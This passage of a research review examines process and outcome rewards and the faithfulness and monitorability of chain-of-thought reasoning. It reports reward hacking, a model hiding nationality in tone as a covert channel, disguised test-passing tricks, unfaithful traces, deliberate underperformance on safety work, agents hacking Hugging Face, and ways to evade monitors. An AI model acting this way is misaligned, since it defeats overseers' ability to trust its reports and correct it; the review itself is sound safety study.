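
### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes training at a scale where that pressure mattered. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek graded the responses with simple rules and test programs. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began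 to check and revise its work without examples of this.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks, whether trained on outcomes or on steps, because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in ways its designers did not want. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists two further objections to step-level rewards from DeepSeek's early attempts: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Uesato and colleagues had largely avoided both problems because GSM8K solutions are short and divided into lines.

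Their reinforcement learning against reward models had also stopped after five rounds, so they may not have trained long enough to see much reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026), a more recent proposal for combining step scores with a verifier, raises the same concern as DeepSeek. It warns against using a learned step-level reward model as the main reward, since the model under training can exploit the reward model's quirks.

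Rewarding only answers left R1-Zero with reasoning traces that were hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, and found that the language reward slightly lowered performance. This reward applies to the trace, but it doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct.

Trace error persists in models that learn from outcomes. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. The reasoning was worst on problems that the model rarely solved at the start, and on some of these it stayed poor throughout training. In one example, the model begins with a correct analysis, makes serious mistakes as it works through the possible cases, and still reaches the right answer, so rewarding the solution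 also reinforces the mistakes.

Rewarding answers may also fail to shape the reasoning at all. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model became more accurate at tasks such as manipulating matrices while its reasoning traces shrank to rough plans or restatements of the problem. Its answers hardly depended on these traces, and a reader could not have used them to check the answers. This is probably because the model could already solve many of the tasks without writing anything out. Larger models working on harder problems may depend more on their traces.

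### Does judging each step prevent tampering?

Uesato and colleagues also argued, but did not test, that process-based feedback avoids rewarding a system for tampering, which means corrupting the source of its own feedback. In their example, an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction could do well by steering them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, an action gets no reward for changing their later preferences, so training does not favor such changes. Developers could also penalize tampering, but only the kinds they can detect.

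The argument depends on how training uses the judgments. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, even when each reward is based on a judgment of a single step, so an early action can still be reinforced for making later judgments more favorable. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in their step-based training by treating each step as a separate episode, with no later rewards to influence.

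At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested how much this matters. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two training methods choose an action a in situation s as follows:

ordinary reinforcement learning: argmax over a of [reward(s, a) + expected later rewards]

MONA: argmax over a of [reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)]

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made before they see any results. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

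In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass, so its measured reward was high even though its code was bad. MONA used the same step-level rewards and led to a lower measured reward, but the code did better on independent tests.

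In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewritten applications never mentioned nationality, but their tone revealed it. The model described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but an otherwise identical English applicant as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped nationalities, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA showed no such dependence on nationality.

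The monitor probably did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is still good evidence that later rewards can turn a readable intermediate step into a covert channel.

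Reward hacking came back when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and its result served as the approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. This result is a reason for caution about the outcome-trained reward models that did so well on GSM8K, because they also score steps by predicting outcomes. That mostly favors sound steps in mathematics, but such a reward model would probably favor a bad step in a task where that step improves the measured outcome.

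So the tampering argument holds up, provided training does not pass later rewards back to earlier actions. The tests were small, using two-step tasks for the language models and a simple grid world for longer sequences. MONA also doesn't prevent a single bad action that impresses the overseer, and it loses good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues intended it for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

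### Checking steps without a learned judge

Much of the 2026 work on step-level rewards tries to avoid both the cost of human labels and the weaknesses of learned judges. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses planning problems to produce step labels in bulk. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) returns to GSM8K and rewards a small model for the share of its steps that match the reference solution. This is cheap, but it can penalize a valid solution that takes another route. Uesato and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they asked human annotators to correct faulty steps. Some corrections stuck too closely to the reference even though the model was following a different, valid approach.

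*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the judge with a program. Each basic operation has a declared input type and output type, and the program checks every step against these types. This requires no step labels and leaves no learned score to exploit. But an operation can return the right type of output and still be the wrong one to use, so the check covers only part of what a human annotator would look for.

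Such a check is often impossible to write outside mathematics and code. *FaithMed* (2026) applies step-level rewards to medical questions that a model answers by searching for evidence. It scores each step on the parts of a rubric that apply at that point, then compares the score with those of other steps taken in similar situations with similar evidence. This rewards the model for using evidence well, even when the final answer alone would not show it. But deciding whether the evidence supports a medical conclusion still takes judgment, so the reward is only as hard to game as the judge that applies the rubric.

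## Does a readable trace that the answer depends on make an AI system safer?

The safety claim in Creswell's two papers on modular reasoning concerns how people can use a readable trace after training, though a trace can also supply rewards during training. Creswell and colleagues argue that people can audit a Selection-Inference trace because it is causal and written in plain language. A reader can see which facts the model relied on and decide whether to trust the answer. If the model combines two unrelated facts and draws a bad conclusion, the reader can replace that conclusion with a correct one and rerun the later steps. Creswell and Shanahan add that a trace helps a reader tell whether an answer rests on the evidence or on prejudices the model picked up from internet text.

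Both papers assert these benefits without testing them. The experiments involve no users or deployed systems, so they don't measure how often readers notice a bad step or fix it. Creswell and colleagues mention law and medicine as possible applications and urge special care in evaluating such a model before deploying it there.

The argument needs four things to be true:

- The answer depends on the trace.
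- The trace includes the reasons that matter.
- People can check it.
- Producing such a trace costs the system little ability.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

In Selection-Inference, the answer mostly depends on the trace by construction, although the 2022 follow-up system still got about 30% of ProofWriter questions right without the facts. Nothing in an ordinary chain of thought ensures this dependence. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the answer changed. The results varied a lot by task. On three of eight multiple-choice tasks, the model's answers with and without reasoning differed less than 10% of the time, while on a set of algebra problems they differed more than 60% of the time. Larger models tended to depend on their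 reasoning less, probably because they could solve more of the questions without it.

A model's answer may depend on only part of its trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted individual steps and found that the steps stopped affecting the answer about 70–85% of the way through the trace. By that point the answer is presumably fixed and the model is only writing out the remaining steps.

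Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran the closest test of the modular idea in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). In their strictest version, one call to the model splits a question into simpler ones, separate calls answer them without seeing the original question, and a last call combines the answers. They truncated and corrupted the reasoning, and in other tests planted misleading cues in the prompt. With separate calls, the answers depended more on the written reasoning and less on the cues than with chain of thought. The method was less accurate than chain of thought but more accurate than answering directly.

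This is decent support for Creswell's design principle, since it comes from another laboratory and from questions less artificial than ProofWriter's. The design is looser than hers in one respect, because the last call includes the original question, so the model can ignore the answers it was supposed to combine.

### Does the trace include the reasons that matter?

A model can follow its written steps and still leave out something that influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, the correct answer to every solved example was "(A)", and in another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found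 one that mentioned the bias.

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, do better than that but still omit a lot. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on an easier set.

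*Lie to Me* (2026) points out that most earlier tests had covered proprietary models or a single open family. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports results from Young (2026), who evaluated 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted the score better than size did. So there is no single figure for how faithful chains of thought are.

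The effect of rewarding right answers on faithfulness is also unsettled. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this training made a model mention hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites other work in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same.

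Hint tests set a demanding standard, because a trace can omit one influence and still tell a reader a good deal. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues tried a different measure on 18 leading models. They asked a second model to predict how the first would answer variations of a question, sometimes showing it the first model's explanation of its original answer:

simulatability gain = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it

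The explanations helped. This is closer to what a user needs to know, which is how the system will behave. But the result is an average, and explanations that are usually informative could still leave out the one influence that matters in a particular case.

### How far does the exception for modules go?

Uesato and colleagues warn that written traces need not represent a model's internal reasoning, "except in strictly modular approaches", and cite Selection-Inference as an example of such an approach. They say this matters most where models might deceive.

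When a model writes a chain of thought in one pass, each new word depends on the internal states it computed for all the earlier words, as well as on the words themselves. The text can therefore support a computation that it doesn't describe. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists this as a separate kind of unfaithfulness, alongside made-up justifications and hidden codes. Selection-Inference rules it out between calls to its modules, because the modules pass on only text that a reader of the trace can also see.

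The exception does not hold inside a module. The selection model sees the question, so it could favor facts that suit its prior beliefs, or even encode a message in its choices. Picking two statements in order from a context of 20 allows 380 selections, more than enough to signal one of four answer options. The inference model would have to decode the message, but Creswell and Shanahan's training gave the two models no incentive to develop a code, because they were trained separately on worked proofs. Training the whole pipeline on right answers would create that incentive. In the loan-application experiment, a model under that sort of pressure learned to signal nationality through tone.

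The inference model also has knowledge of its own. Creswell and colleagues noticed that their 280-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one when choosing among options, and suggested that the larger model might have stronger prior beliefs. For example, it might answer that sheep are afraid of wolves even when the context contradicts this. They left this for further study. If they are right, a more capable module can guess more from the sentences it receives, so hiding the question restricts it less.

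### Can people check it?

The printed Selection-Inference traces are a few short sentences long, and most readers could check them. Traces on more difficult subjects are harder to check. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where measurements of area and power consumption are enough to reward a good design, but judging each decision takes an expert. They conclude that feedback on steps can compete with feedback on outcomes in general only if people get better at understanding the work, perhaps with help from AI.

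Showing people more of an AI's reasoning doesn't always help them. Google DeepMind's safety team studied how well human raters verify facts in AI outputs. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar report that evidence gathered by an AI helped the raters a lot, but that adding details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust the AI too much and lower their accuracy. In Creswell's terms, this result favors showing the selections over the inferences, although these raters were not reading modular traces. It also fits the earlier finding that people tend to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions.

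A second model now does much of the reading. OpenAI runs automated monitors over the reasoning and actions of its most capable models whenever they use tools, and during internal use the system alerts people who can stop the work. In Creswell's papers, the reader is a user inspecting one answer. People who rely on a monitor see mostly what it flags, so safety also depends on how well the monitor detects problems.

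### What does the restriction cost?

Making the answer depend on a readable trace reduced accuracy only slightly on the 2022 benchmarks, but those problems included all the necessary facts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that accuracy fell on broader questions.

The larger drawback probably appeared once reinforcement learning on final answers began to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through such training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. To do this, a model must be able to make wrong guesses in its trace and start again. Selection-Inference adds every inference to the context as a fact and has no way to withdraw one. Free-form training also needs far fewer examples of good steps. These differences probably explain why leading developers chose long free-form reasoning over restricted modules.

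### The case for monitoring free-form reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a separate safety argument for free-form traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations. They argue that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehavior that its actions alone would not, though they accept that some will go unnoticed. They call the opportunity fragile because further training could make traces less readable and new designs could let models reason without text. According to TNW (2026), they asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

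Korbak and colleagues list training on the trace itself among the threats to monitoring, which puts monitoring in conflict with process-based feedback. A reward for good steps acts on the same text that a safety monitor reads, so it may teach a model to write steps that only look good. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing certain content in a trace can push a model to hide bad intentions without changing its behavior. Imitating correct proofs, as Creswell and Shanahan's modules did, carries less of this risk because the training doesn't search for text that a judge rates highly.

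Shah and Farquhar answer the evidence of unfaithfulness with what they call the necessity argument. They say that models often leave things out of their traces, but mostly on easy tasks, where they could get the answer without writing anything. The most worrying misbehavior, such as planning a complicated sabotage, would take a lot of reasoning. If a model can't do that reasoning without writing it down, the trace must contain relevant information, even if it is incomplete.

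This is a good reply to the hint experiments. A model that has been given the answer to a hard science question no longer needs to work it out, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence about tasks with no shortcut. The reply doesn't cover biases that need no reasoning, such as a tendency to favor certain loan applicants. Shah and Farquhar also acknowledge that a model's need for the trace shows only that the information is there, and that people may not be able to understand it. For now, they say, models tend to think in understandable language because they learned from human text.

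There is also some practical support for monitoring. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what Davies and Bearman call arguably the most significant acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI said afterwards that its monitoring of reasoning traces would likely have caught them, but the monitoring was not running at the time.

### What the 2026 system cards report

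The necessity argument weakens as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can understand its behavior from its reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra can do far more than earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task it can complete with 50% success in this mode at roughly 15 to 40 minutes of human work. The estimate is rough because the existing tests were too short for the model.

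OpenAI used an evaluation suite that Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Astra performs a task, and a monitoring model answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Its score combines the two things it has to get right:

g-mean² = share of positive cases it detects × share of negative cases it clears

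A monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. The gap mostly disappeared when Astra wrote long traces.

The gap did not close everywhere. When researchers added a patient's opinion to the prompts for one set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of that opinion. Turpin and colleagues had found the same thing three years earlier. However, Astra cited the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than its predecessor did. On some impossible coding tasks, Astra described a trick for passing the tests as ordinary code organization, while the older model more openly called it a way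 around the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment. Astra can also sometimes escape monitoring when researchers instruct it to, although OpenAI found no sign that it hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

The other companies' reports are less worrying but also describe problems. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though it describes the reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic scores its models for unfaithful thinking and keeps finding some, though less in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers rate legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and Google DeepMind already reports such a rating. The three companies define and measure legibility differently, so their results don't show whose traces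 are most readable. Traces also aren't always readable by default. When OpenAI published excerpts of reasoning from a case of agent misbehavior, it added plain-language translations.

### What survives of the modular idea

Creswell and Shanahan saw their system as part of a trend they called algorithmic prompting, in which a program combines calls to a model using sequences, conditional branches and loops. Today's agents work similarly. A program passes the model's commands to outside tools, returns the results and calls the model again, often with several models working together. Reward models that score partial solutions also descend from Creswell and Shanahan's value function.

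The restriction that made the trace causal is mostly absent from leading models. They reason with the whole task in view, and nothing forces them to use only the statements they cite. The record of an agent's actions is still causal, because a command has to run before it can change a file. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI expects them to catch many severe and destructive acts without any reasoning trace.

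A record of an agent's actions doesn't show why it took them. If a model does badly on safety research, its actions may look the same whether it failed on purpose or lacked the skill. OpenAI gives this as a case where the reasoning trace is still needed, and is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations instead.
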